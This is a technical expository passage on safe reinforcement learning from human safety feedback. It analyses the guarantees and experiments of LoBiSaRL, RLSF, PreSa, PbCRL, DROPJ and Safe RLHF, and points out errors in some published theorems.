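### Scoring an action from noisy labels

In 2024 Wachi and colleagues introduced LoBiSaRL, short for "Long-term Binary-feedback Safe RL", for agents that do not know where their actions lead. It describes each pair of state and action by $m$ known features, $\phi(s,a)$, and assumes that

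$$\Pr(\text{label is "safe"}) = \mu\big(f^\star(s,a)\big), \qquad f^\star(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), w^\star\rangle .$$

Here $\mu$ is the link function, usually the S-shaped (logistic) curve from the Bradley–Terry model, and $w^\star$ contains the unknown weights. The agent receives a label after every action it takes, whereas in SABRE it requests labels for actions it has not tried.

From the labels so far, the agent computes the most likely weights $\hat w$. It then lowers each score by an allowance for error:

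$$\ell_{\text{GLM}}(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \hat w\rangle - \beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{W^{-1}} .$$

The matrix $W$ summarises the features of the actions labelled so far, and the allowance is large for combinations of features that rarely occurred among them. The bound comes from *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017), which studies choices such as which news story or advertisement to show a visitor. Each of those choices can be judged by itself, but in driving, a choice that is safe now must also leave the car a safe choice later.

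### How far the agent can drift

To look ahead without knowing the transitions, LoBiSaRL relies on limits on how fast the features, the state and a *conservative policy* $\pi^\sharp$ can change. The features may change by at most $L_\phi$ per unit of distance between two states or two actions. The designer supplies the conservative policy, which must move the state by at most $\bar d$ per step. For an autonomous car, Wachi and colleagues suggest driving at a low constant speed, and the bound must hold even when the wheels slip. If the agent's action differs from the conservative one by $x$, the state may move up to $\eta x$ further. A constant $L_\sharp$ limits how much the conservative policy can change from one state to the next.

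Unlike SABRE's safe policy, the conservative policy doesn't have to be safe everywhere. A robot that creeps forward one centimetre per step falls if it starts at the top of the stairs, but if it starts far enough away, it cannot reach the stairs before the episode ends.

This gives a lower bound on the score that needs no labels. The agent begins with the score of the conservative action in the starting state and subtracts the largest drop that could have occurred since:

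$$\ell_{\text{Lip}}(s_t,a_t) = f^\star\big(s_1,\pi^\sharp(s_1)\big) - L_1\Big\{L_2\,t + L_3\sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} x_\tau + x_t\Big\},$$

where $x_\tau$ is the largest difference from the conservative action that the agent allows itself at step $\tau$, and

$$L_1 = \sqrt{m}\,L_\phi, \qquad L_2 = (1+L_\sharp)\,\bar d, \qquad L_3 = 2 + \eta\,(1+L_\sharp).$$

The agent uses the higher of the two bounds, written $\ell(s_t,a_t)$. Early in training, this is typically the bound from smoothness. As labels accumulate, the bound from the fitted weights may become the higher one, and the agent can then move more freely.

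The smoothness bound contains the *true* score of the first action, so the designer must know before training how safe the starting state is, along with all the constants.

### The condition for choosing an action

Let $z$ be the lowest acceptable score and $T$ the last step. The agent may take action $a_t$ if

$$\ell(s_t,a_t) - L_1\Big\{L_2\,(T-t) + (L_3-1)\,x_t + L_3\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T-1}x_\tau + x_T\Big\} \ge z .$$

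The term with $T-t$ accounts for the drift that remains even if the agent acts conservatively until the end. The term with $x_t$ accounts for a bold action now. The last two terms account for bold actions later, so an agent that plans to act boldly later must act less boldly now.

Suppose the vacuuming robot's conservative policy moves it 1 centimetre per step, and its score can fall by at most 0.03 per centimetre. Take $L_\sharp = 0$ and $\eta = 1$, so that $L_3 = 3$. Each remaining step can then lower the score by up to 0.03. Moving 5 centimetres further than the conservative policy can lower it by up to $0.03 \times 2 \times 5 = 0.3$, as much as ten steps of the conservative policy. The 5 centimetres count twice because the robot may end up that much closer to the stairs, and because its next action, if conservative, will differ from this one by the same distance.

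With a certified score of 9.5, a limit of 8.5 and 20 steps left, the robot has a margin of $9.5 - 0.6 - 8.5 = 0.4$, so the condition allows this move, though it would not with 45 steps left. The condition becomes more permissive towards the end because it ignores everything after step $T$. A car could therefore meet it throughout an episode and finish one metre from the wall at full speed. This is harmless if a simulator then resets the car, but dangerous on a real road.

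In practice, LoBiSaRL sets the terms for later steps to zero, assuming that the agent will behave conservatively from the next step on. The agent takes its preferred action if that action passes the check, and otherwise takes the closest action that passes. Training maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the conservative policy, and LoBiSaRL adjusts the penalty based on the smallest safety margin in the previous episode.

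The printed algorithm does not cover the case where no action passes the check. This can happen even after an earlier check succeeded, because the agent may know less about its new state than about the old one. The proof suggests that the agent can then switch to conservative behaviour, which the last successful check already covered for the rest of the episode. This fallback is not available at the first step, because there is no earlier check.

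### The theorem and its arithmetic

If an action passes the full check, every remaining action has a score of at least $z$, provided that the labels were not misleading, which has probability at least $1-\Delta$. Each remaining action is then safe with probability at least $\mu(z)$. There are $T-t+1$ of them, so multiplying the probabilities gives

$$\Pr\big(\text{actions } t,\dots,T \text{ are all safe}\big) \ge \mu(z)^{T-t+1} .$$

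Theorem 1 in the preprint states something else. It promises a probability of at least $1-\delta$, with

$$\delta = 1 - \big(1-\mu(z)\big)^{T-t} .$$

With 50 steps and $\mu(z) = 0.9998$, the product is 99%, as before. The printed formula gives $0.0002^{49}$, or about $10^{-181}$, and this shrinks as each step becomes safer. The error seems to come from the last lines of the proof, which give $1-\mu(z)$ as the lowest probability of a "safe" label, although the paper earlier defines $z$ so that $\mu(z)$ is that probability. The exponent is also one too small, which treats the last action of an episode as certain to be safe.

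The same formula appears on Wachi and colleagues' poster for the 2024 AAAI conference and in their slides, where the theorem is labeled "informal". Both also have a minus sign in front of $(L_3-1)\,x_t$, which would mean that bold actions increase the safety margin. The preprint has the correct plus sign.

The method still works, because the algorithm uses only $z$ and the corrected bound follows from the same argument. But if a designer used the printed formula to choose $z$ for a 99% chance of a safe 50-step episode, the minimum score would be about −8.5 instead of +8.5. The robot could then take actions that people label "unsafe" 99.98% of the time.

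### What the condition demands of the world

Wachi and colleagues assume that the feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most $\sqrt m$, so no score can exceed $\sqrt m$. A score of 8.5 therefore requires at least 73 features. With 10 features, the highest possible score is 3.2, which corresponds to a 96% probability of safety per step. Even with perfect knowledge of the weights, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a 50-step episode would be only 13%.

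Shrinking the features to length 1 stretches the weights by the same factor, although the paper describes these length limits as involving no loss of generality. A designer who knows a higher limit on the weights can use it in place of $\sqrt m$. That raises the cap on the score, but it also raises $L_1$, and therefore the cost of every step, in the same proportion.

The horizon matters even more. Take a robot with 100 features that starts with the highest possible score, 10, and loses at most 0.03 per step under the conservative policy:

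| Steps in the episode | Lowest certified score | Guaranteed chance of a safe episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.73 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 8.53 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 7.03 | 92% |
| 200 | 4.03 | 3% |

The guarantee drops sharply because the certified score falls while the number of steps that could go wrong rises. The theorem also applies the lowest score to every step. Using each step's own certified score instead improves the figure for 200 steps to about 55%, which is still of little use.

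This robot has barely enough margin to behave conservatively for 50 steps. A loss of 0.03 per step means it needs about 330 conservative steps to get from the safest place in the house to a place where an action is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If each of these steps moves it 1 centimetre, the two places must be at least 3.3 metres apart.

The car fares worse because at 100 km/h it moves 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, whatever the driver does. The limit $\bar d$ has to hold in every state, so with ten decisions per second it must be at least 2.8 metres. For a 50-step episode, which lasts five seconds, the required distance between the safest place and even odds grows to about 900 metres. A wall that becomes dangerous only over the last 48 metres does not meet this requirement. Since $L_\phi$ describes the steepest change anywhere, such a wall makes the check fail even on an empty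 road, for any episode longer than about half a second. A lower top speed would reduce the drift, but a slow car can simply stop. LoBiSaRL allows states with no safe action as long as the agent stays away from them, but it cannot handle the car example that motivates it.

In the 2021 paper, Wachi and colleagues argued against this assumption because safety in traffic can change steeply when a pedestrian or another vehicle appears. They presented SPO-LF as a method that doesn't require smoothness, which was possible because it requires knowing where each action leads. LoBiSaRL works without that knowledge but needs smoothness again.

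The fixed limit on movement per step also requires random disturbances to be bounded, which is a strong assumption. Wheel slip has a natural maximum, but wind gusts are often modeled with a normal distribution, which has none. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that under random disturbances, keeping the state within its limits generally cannot be guaranteed with certainty without a further assumption, such as bounded disturbances. For a drone in normally distributed gusts, no value of $\bar d$ is large enough to cover every gust. The designer would have to choose a value that gusts rarely exceed and add the chance of exceeding it to the other risks.

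### How many labels the bound needs

More labels can relax the smoothness bound only if the bound from the fitted weights is valid. In the 2021 paper this requires that the labels cover every direction of the feature space well enough:

$$\lambda_{\min}(W) \ge 512\,\frac{\sigma^2 M^2}{\xi^4}\Big(m^2 + \log\frac{1}{\Delta}\Big).$$

The left side measures how much data the learner has in the direction it has explored least. On the right, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $M$ is the largest curvature of the link function, and $\xi$ is its smallest slope over the relevant range. The 2024 paper uses the same kind of bound but does not restate the condition.

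With a straight-line link function, which the 2021 grid test used, $M$ is zero and the condition disappears. With a logistic curve, 73 features and scores up to 8.5, $\xi$ is about 0.00007, and the condition requires roughly $10^{22}$ labels. The estimates may well be accurate much sooner, but the proof doesn't establish this. The 2021 paper suggests giving the agent some labelled data at the start, or keeping it inside a region known to be safe until the condition holds, but neither is feasible when the condition requires $10^{22}$ labels.

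A designer who wants the guarantee therefore has to rely on the smoothness bound, which requires knowing the starting action's score. Without the model, showing with 95% confidence that this one action is 99.98% safe would take about 15,000 "safe" answers in a row.

Newer work tries to learn the transitions without such distance limits. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each transition probability from samples and plan for the worst case within those ranges. Their *shield*, a filter on the agent's actions, permits exactly the policies that are safe in that worst case. With high confidence, the agent is then also safe in the real environment, and its reward improves as more samples narrow the ranges. But the designer has to define safety as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements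 such as "the robot never reaches the bottom of the stairs". The method therefore only has to learn how the house responds to the robot's actions, while LoBiSaRL also has to learn from people which actions are harmful.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi and colleagues, 2025) handles safety by choosing a *target return*, the total reward the policy should aim for, instead of judging each action. It models how actual returns depend on the target and proves that its search finds a nearly optimal target while staying safe with high probability, from learning through operation.

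### The test on random grids

Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 random worlds of 20 × 20 squares. Each episode had 50 steps, and the agent moved in the direction it chose 80% of the time. It began in a corner, far from the squares with the most reward, with 10 labelled samples. The table gives rewards as a share of what an agent that ignores safety earned:

| Method | Reward | Unsafe actions |
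|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Straight-line model of safety | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Checks one step at a time | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

The step-by-step method is the most useful comparison because it also fits a link-function model to the labels but checks only the current action. Looking ahead eliminated its 3.3 unsafe actions but reduced its reward by about 12%. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that LoBiSaRL is often too conservative. The straight-line model did worse than LoBiSaRL on both safety and reward, which suggests that a poor link function can hurt performance, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

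Seeing no unsafe actions in 100 worlds does not rule out some risk. If 3% of such worlds led to an unsafe action, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

The theorem also probably doesn't explain the result. The paper does not report the number of features, the constants, the value of $z$ or the conservative policy behind these figures. But all four actions move the agent by one square unless it hits a wall, so a valid $\bar d$ is at least one square. At the first step, the check must allow for 49 further moves, which is enough to reach any square, since none is more than 38 moves from the starting corner. If the check passed with valid constants, every square would therefore have a score of at least $z$, and the random agent would probably not have taken 23 unsafe actions. In worlds with hazards, valid constants would have left the agent with no approved action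 at the start. The program must have run with constants that were too small for the proof, or without a passing check. The test shows that the look-ahead rule works well in these grids, but not that the guarantee applied to them.

### A wrong label or a real danger

LoBiSaRL's model does not distinguish between two reasons why an action might have a 99% probability of being labelled "safe". The action may always be safe, but people mislabel it 1% of the time. Or people may always label it correctly, but the action goes wrong 1% of the time, for example because a wheel slips. Both cases produce the same labels in the long run, so the learner fits the same weights. Over 50 steps, the robot has no accidents in the first case, but has at least one in about 40% of episodes in the second.

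Wachi and colleagues define safety as a fixed property of each state and action, which the agent observes with noise. But in their theorem they multiply the probabilities of "safe" labels as if these were the probabilities of safe outcomes.

If all the noise is human error, treating it as danger is cautious, but it can leave the robot with no action it is allowed to take. Suppose people wrongly answer "unsafe" 1% of the time, even when the robot is standing still in the middle of the kitchen. No action can then score above $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, far below the 8.5 needed for a 50-step episode to be safe with 99% probability. The best possible guarantee for those 50 steps is about 60%, and neither more labels nor more features can improve it.

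The guarantee is false when people label unsafe outcomes "safe". If an action goes wrong 2% of the time and people overlook half of these cases, they label it "safe" 99% of the time. The theorem then gives about a 60% chance of a safe 50-step episode, but the true chance is 36%.

Asking several people about the same event can distinguish mistaken labels from real accidents, but asking more people about more events can't. Suppose three people each watch recordings of the same 1,000 actions, and 1% of their 3,000 labels are "unsafe". If the 30 "unsafe" labels are independent mistakes, nearly all of them will fall on different recordings. If they reflect real accidents, all three people will pick out the same 10 recordings. LoBiSaRL's model can't represent this information because it has a single probability for each state and action. A designer could estimate the error rate separately and correct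 the labels before fitting the weights, but this would still miss any accident that the camera did not show.

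## Labels on whole stretches of behaviour

LoBiSaRL requires a label after every action, so a 50-step episode needs 50 labels. Labelling the whole episode at once requires only one, but if that label is "unsafe", the learner has to work out which step caused it or learn without knowing.

### Finding the unsafe step

Suppose the owner of the vacuuming robot calls a run "unsafe" if it passes through at least one unsafe place, and "safe" otherwise. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* gives its evaluators this rule because people are less consistent when they count unsafe moments or judge by feel. The owner labels three runs, all correctly:

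| Run | Places visited | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | kitchen, hall, landing, bathroom | unsafe |
| 2 | kitchen, hall, study | safe |
| 3 | hall, bathroom, bedroom | safe |

After run 1, any of the four places could be unsafe, alone or with others, which makes 15 possibilities. Run 2 shows that the kitchen and the hall are safe, which leaves three possibilities: the landing, the bathroom or both. Run 3 shows that the bathroom is safe, so the landing is unsafe.

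"Safe" labels provide most of the information here, because each one shows that every place in its run is safe. If the owner had called run 3 "unsafe", five possibilities would remain. For instance, the bathroom alone could explain both unsafe runs, or the landing and the bedroom could explain them together.

More labels don't always help. If the only way to the bathroom is across the landing, every run through the bathroom is labelled "unsafe", so no number of labels can show that the bathroom itself is safe. A wrong "safe" label is more dangerous, because a single one on run 1 would permanently mark the landing as safe.

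A person can also label shorter pieces of a run, called *segments*. Labelling five segments of ten steps each narrows the search more than giving one label to all fifty steps, but it requires five times as many labels.

### One label per episode

Chatterji and colleagues avoid the search altogether by scoring the trajectory as a whole. They describe each trajectory by $d$ known features $\phi(\tau)$, such as the area cleaned and the number of bumps, and assume that

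$$\Pr(\text{label is "success"}) = \mu\big(w_\star^\top \phi(\tau)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the logistic curve and $w_\star$ contains the unknown weights. Before each episode, the agent fits the weights to the labels so far and estimates from experience where its actions lead. It adds a bonus for anything it knows poorly and runs the policy with the highest estimated success rate, bonus included. This is *optimism*, the reverse of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues recommend for a fixed set of comparisons.

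Let $V^{(t)}$ be the success rate of the policy in episode $t$, and $V^\star$ the best possible rate. The *regret* after $N$ episodes is the total shortfall, $\sum_t (V^\star - V^{(t)})$. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, it is at most

$$\Big[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA} + H^2 + \sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3 + B^{3/2}\big)\Big]\sqrt{N},$$

plus a term that does not grow with $N$. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, both finite. The features have length at most 1, the weights have length at most a known $B$, and $\kappa$ is large when the logistic curve is nearly flat somewhere in the range of possible scores.

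With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 10 features and $B = 5$, $\kappa$ is about 150. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound drops below $N$ only after about 1.6 billion episodes. Until then it guarantees nothing, because the regret can never exceed $N$. The theorem shows that one label per episode is enough in principle, but it gives no useful estimate of how many episodes a robot needs.

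Finding the optimistic policy may also take too much computing time. Chatterji and colleagues give a second algorithm that is efficient if the features add up over the steps and the agent can explore every direction of the feature space. Its regret grows with $N^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt N$, so cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many episodes, compared with 100 times for the first algorithm.

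Both theorems concern success, not a safety limit, and an agent that maximises its chance of success can sometimes do better by gambling. For example, a run with a score of −2 so far has a 12% chance of a "success" label, and a coin toss that adds or subtracts 2 points raises this to 26%. At a score of +2, the same coin toss lowers the chance from 88% to 74%. The best policy can therefore depend on the whole run so far, and it may take more risks after a bad start.

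A designer could instead have the label mean "safe". The regret would then be the expected number of unsafe episodes beyond those of the safest policy. The theorem's upper bound on that number grows forever, though ever more slowly. The robot would have no reason to clean, and the bonus would steer it towards places it knows nothing about, which might include the stairs. Its actions in the first episode are completely random.

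### From segment labels to state labels

RLSF, the method in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, does look for the unsafe steps. It assumes that every pair of state and action is either safe or unsafe, and that a segment is safe only if all its steps are:

$$p(\text{segment is safe}) = \prod_t p(s_t,a_t).$$

Maximum likelihood works badly here. If the learner starts by giving each of 500 steps a 90% chance of being safe, the estimated probability that all of them are safe is the product, about $10^{-23}$. An "unsafe" label already has a predicted probability of almost 1, so receiving one barely changes the learner's estimate of any step.

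RLSF instead copies each segment's label to every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for each step is the share of its copied labels that are "safe", and RLSF treats the step as unsafe if this share is below one half. In the three runs above, the landing has no "safe" labels out of one, the kitchen and the bathroom each have one out of two, and the hall has two out of three. RLSF therefore treats only the landing as unsafe, which agrees with the deduction.

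The two approaches can give different results. If the robot goes from the kitchen to the landing in two further runs, the kitchen has one "safe" label out of four, and RLSF classifies it as unsafe although run 2 had already shown it to be safe. However, RLSF can tolerate a wrong label. If the landing has nine "unsafe" labels and one mistaken "safe" label, RLSF still classifies it as unsafe.

When all labels are correct, RLSF can mistake a safe step for an unsafe one but not the reverse, because every segment that contains an unsafe step is labelled unsafe. The paper uses this to prove that any policy that meets the limit on average cost under the learned costs also meets it under the true costs. The proof requires every state to appear in the labelled data, including harmful ones such as the robot lying at the bottom of the stairs. It also assumes exact shares, but the program estimates them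 with a neural network, which can be wrong in either direction.

The caution can also make safe states count as unsafe. If every run starts in the kitchen and 60% of the runs are unsafe, the kitchen counts as unsafe however many runs the owner labels. In the paper's driving simulator, an untrained policy was so unsafe that evaluators would have labelled every long segment "unsafe", and RLSF could have learned nothing. The experiments there used one-step segments.

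To ask fewer questions, RLSF shows people only *novel* trajectories, which contain at least a set number of states unlike any in the trajectories already labelled. A hash function gives similar states the same code, so the program can check for novelty by counting. As training goes on, the agent reaches fewer new states, and the questions gradually stop without a preset schedule. In one comparison, this rule led to about 1,950 questions and worked better than choosing trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, each with a budget of 2,000 questions.

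In the tests, a script with access to the true costs supplied all the labels, so they contained no human error. With one label per episode, 1.9% of the steps in a task called Point Circle were violations, compared with 11% and 35% for two rival methods that received a label for every trajectory. An agent that knew the true costs had a violation rate of 0.4% in its best run. In an episode of 500 steps, a rate of 1.9% would still mean nine or ten unsafe steps. In Walker2d, where the limit applies to speed, the method's violation rate was 0.05%.

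The harder tasks, with small obstacles that the robot touches only briefly, needed a label for every step. RLSF stayed within the cost limit in three of these four tasks. In Car Goal its cost was 41.3 against a limit of 40, and the agent with known costs also exceeded the limit there. These empirical results support whole-episode labels only where the danger depends on position or speed.

The learned costs also transferred between robots. Doggo, trained with costs learned from a simpler robot, broke the limit no more often than one trained with the true costs. This fits Ray and colleagues' conjecture that learned prohibitions transfer well, although they were considering transfer between tasks.

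### Learning the policy without a cost model

RLSF still has to learn a cost function and then train a policy on it. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, argue against this two-step approach for long tasks. A robot makes hundreds of decisions in such a task, whereas a language model giving one response makes only one, so errors in the robot's reward and cost models add up. If a cost model's estimate is 0.01 too low at each step, the total is 10 too low after 1,000 steps, which is half of the strictest limit in one of their test suites. Constrained reinforcement learning adds further difficulties.

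Their method, PreSa, learns the policy directly from a fixed set of recordings. For each pair of segments, a person picks the one that does the task better and labels each segment "safe" or "unsafe". The comparisons shape the policy much as in DPO. For the labels, PreSa extends the idea of KTO from single responses to segments. It scores a segment $\tau$ by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under a reference policy that imitates the recordings:

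$$\psi(\tau) = \beta \sum_t \gamma^t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad P(\text{label } y) = \sigma\big(y\,(\psi(\tau) - z)\big).$$

Here $y$ is $+1$ for "safe" and $-1$ for "unsafe", and $z$ is the average score of all segments. Training fits the comparisons as well as possible while keeping the average probability of the correct safety label above a threshold, such as 0.95. A multiplier on the safety term rises whenever this average falls below the threshold.

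PreSa doesn't identify the unsafe step either. An "unsafe" label makes every action in the segment less likely, including the harmless ones, and only other segments labelled "safe" can make those more likely again. In the simulated tests, a "safe" label is also weaker evidence than in the three runs above. A segment one tenth of the full length counts as safe if its cost is at most a tenth of the limit, so it may contain some unsafe steps.

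Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks, with 10,000 pairs of segments per task and labels computed from the true costs. They count a policy as safe if its cost, divided by the limit, is at most 1. Their full results give these totals:

| Method | Safety information | Tasks over the limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | segment labels | 7 of 38 | 0.30 |
| *Safe RLHF*, adapted to control tasks | segment labels and learned models | 26 of 38 | 0.39 |
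| Imitating segments labelled "safe" | segment labels | 17 of 38 | 0.35 |
| Imitating whole safe runs | true costs | 7 of 38 | 0.34 |

PreSa was much safer than the other methods that learned from labels, but it earned less reward. It exceeded the cost limit as often as plain imitation of safe runs, which needs the true costs to identify those runs. It sometimes exceeded the limit by a wide margin, with a cost of 5.9 times the limit in one speed-limited task. Its average cost over all 21 Safety Gym tasks was 1.23, which is above the limit. The average for the ten tasks selected for the main text is 0.89, although the paper gives it as 0.78.

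Each of these costs is an average over three limits. In the DroneCircle task, PreSa's average cost was 0.72, which counts as safe, but its cost under the strictest limit was 1.34.

When Gong and colleagues flipped 10% of the safety labels in four tasks, all four policies trained with PreSa stayed within the limit. With 30% flipped, two of them exceeded it.

They also tested PreSa with human labels and human judges in two simulated driving tasks. The judges called 85% of PreSa's runs safe, against 63% for the adapted *Safe RLHF* and 77% for a policy trained only on overall preferences. If each figure is based on 60 runs, PreSa's lead over *Safe RLHF* is clear, but its 8-point lead over the preference-only policy could easily be chance.

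Gong and colleagues also prove a lemma about safety. With high probability, PreSa's average score for predicting the labels is nearly the same on the recordings as on new segments from the same source. For 20,000 segments and 95% confidence, the difference is at most about 0.01 plus a term for the complexity of the policy class. They conclude that a policy that passes on the recordings will, with high confidence, also be safe in use.

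The lemma is about predicting labels, so it doesn't show that the new policy is safe. That policy produces segments of its own, from a different source than the labelled ones. Training may steer the robot away from an action that people labelled "unsafe" and towards one that nobody recorded. The evidence for safety comes from the tests.

### When unsafe runs differ widely

A label doesn't show how bad an unsafe run was. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that this matters because one accident often leads to others. A robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to be unsafe for the next few steps too, so a few runs have very high costs.

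Suppose eight runs have a cost of 10 each and two have a cost of 80 each, with a limit of 20 on the average. The true average is 24, which breaks the limit. A cost model that assigns 30 instead of 80 to the two bad runs still ranks and labels all ten correctly, but its average is 14. An agent trained on this model could take more risks while its estimated average stayed within the limit.

Their method, PbCRL, learns costs from comparisons and from safety labels, since comparisons alone cannot place the limit. It shifts the limit to zero and replaces the usual loss for an unsafe trajectory, $-\log \sigma(\hat C)$, with

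$$-\log \sigma(\hat C - k),$$

where $\hat C$ is the learned cost and $k > 0$ is the width of a *dead zone* above the limit. Training now pushes unsafe trajectories past $k$ and not just past zero. At $\hat C = 1$ with $k = 1$, the push is 0.50 instead of 0.27. The dead zone also works as a safety margin. Taken alone, this loss gives a trajectory that half of the people call unsafe a cost of $k/2$, although it lies exactly on the limit.

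Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail than the usual loss does, but not that the tail has the right weight. In their tests, the learned costs matched the true ones best at $k = 1$, while $k = 2$ overshot and made the agent too cautious. PbCRL therefore adjusts $k$ during training until the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that people label "unsafe". This corrects the number of runs predicted to be unsafe but does not ensure that their costs are the right size, since two unsafe runs in ten is the same share whether their costs are 30 or 80. A further term in the loss favours costs that are more spread out, which gives the policy a clearer training signal.

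To reduce the work of labelling during training, PbCRL first fits its costs to comparisons and labels collected in advance and then corrects them with small batches from the current policy. The table gives the true cost and the reward in its three navigation tasks:

| Task and limit | PbCRL | RLSF | Usual loss | True costs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 18.5, reward 23.4 | 8.2, reward 5.8 | 27.0, reward 24.3 | 20.7, reward 23.5 |
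| Push, 35 | 34.9, reward 3.2 | 20.1, reward 1.1 | 41.9, reward 4.1 | 36.2, reward 4.8 |
| Button, 40 | 37.5, reward 8.7 | 4.3, reward −2.0 | 50.8, reward 9.0 | 38.3, reward 9.0 |

PbCRL's average cost was below the limit in all three tasks and in three walking and running tasks, while with the usual loss it exceeded the limit in five of the six. The margins are thin, though, and in Push the average was 34.9 with a spread of about 3 between runs, so some of the five training runs probably ended above the limit of 35.

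RLSF was far too cautious here, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the way it learns the cost function from segments. In the paper that introduced RLSF, where every step had a label, it earned a reward of about 24 in two versions of the Goal task, though under a cost limit of 40. Segment length may matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

In a small test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, an AI judge preferred PbCRL's responses for harmlessness 82% of the time and *Safe RLHF*'s 77% of the time.

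A second theorem states that PbCRL converges to a locally optimal policy, assuming that the cost model learns much faster than the policy, and the policy much faster than the multiplier that enforces the limit. The theorem applies the limit to the learned costs, so it does not guarantee that PbCRL keeps the true costs within the limit. That result was measured in experiments. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework assumes error-free feedback.

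### Collecting bad examples in a learned simulator

All these methods learn about danger from runs in which something went wrong. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, move those runs into a simulator that the program itself has learned. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

1. A neural network learns a *world model* from recordings of past drives. It compresses each camera image into a short code and predicts the next code from the driver's action.
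2. A person drives in this simulated world for a few minutes and is free to go off the road or hit other cars.
3. The program cuts the drives into segments and shows them in pairs. The person picks the better one and gives a reason, for instance that the other car drove onto the grass. The program fits a reward model to these answers.
4. The real agent plans by simulating many action sequences in the world model. It carries out the first few actions of the sequence with the highest reward and then plans again.

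An earlier method, ReQueST, also asked people about simulated clips, but it computed new clips after every round of answers, so the person had to wait. In tests with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that letting a person create the clips in one sitting greatly reduced the computation needed and could improve the driving.

The reason for a preference changes how strongly the comparison counts. An ordinary preference might enter the training data as 0.75 and a preference for safety reasons as 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1 between the segments. With a value of 1, a larger difference always fits better, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. But the reason still applies to the whole segment. A person told "It drove onto the grass" would know which moments were bad, while the reward model receives only the number.

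DROPJ includes safety in the reward instead of setting a separate limit on it, and the weights act as a penalty that the designer has to choose. The evidence for safety is again experimental. In a car-racing game with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that reasons could make the driving significantly safer, or reduce the kind of harm the user cared about most, though sometimes performance or another kind of safety got worse.

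Training endangers nobody, because every crash happens in the simulator. But if none of the recorded drives includes a collision, the world model has to simulate crashes without any examples to learn from, and the person may be judging crashes that could never happen in reality.

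## Keeping average harm below a limit

With DROPJ, the designer decides how heavily to penalise harm. Most constrained training of language models instead adjusts the penalty automatically, raising it while average harm is above the limit and lowering it once harm is below. This worked well in practice before anyone had a proof for it. The proofs that followed in 2026 differ mainly in whether they allow harm to exceed the limit during training.

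### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* started this line of work with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Crowdworkers first label each response harmless if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, and harmful otherwise. They then compare responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they don't have to weigh the two qualities against each other. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is ranked higher for helpfulness and a refusal is ranked higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

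The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The other answers train a cost model $C$. Write $y_1$ for the more harmful response in a pair and $y_0$ for the less harmful one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled harmless. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_0)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_0 C(y_0)\big)\big].$$

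The first term ranks the responses, and the second sets zero cost at the point where people begin to call a response harmful. Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 1 and a harmless one a cost of −1. The comparison contributes 0.13 to the loss and each label 0.31. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.13, but the harmless response now has a cost of 2, and its label contributes 2.13. Training therefore moves the costs back towards the right zero point, which comparisons alone could not do.

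The policy then has to keep its average cost below zero, with an optional buffer $d$:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0 .$$

To solve this, *Safe RLHF* uses a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$, which serves as an adjustable penalty:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big].$$

If a policy breaks the limit, the inner maximum is infinite, so an exact solution always meets the limit. In practice the program alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, gives an update rule for the multiplier:

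$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and a moving average of recent costs stands in for $J_C$. The multiplier can never become negative under this rule, but it reacts slowly when it is small. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a policy that stays 0.5 above the limit, it takes about 180 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1 and only about 20 more to reach 10.

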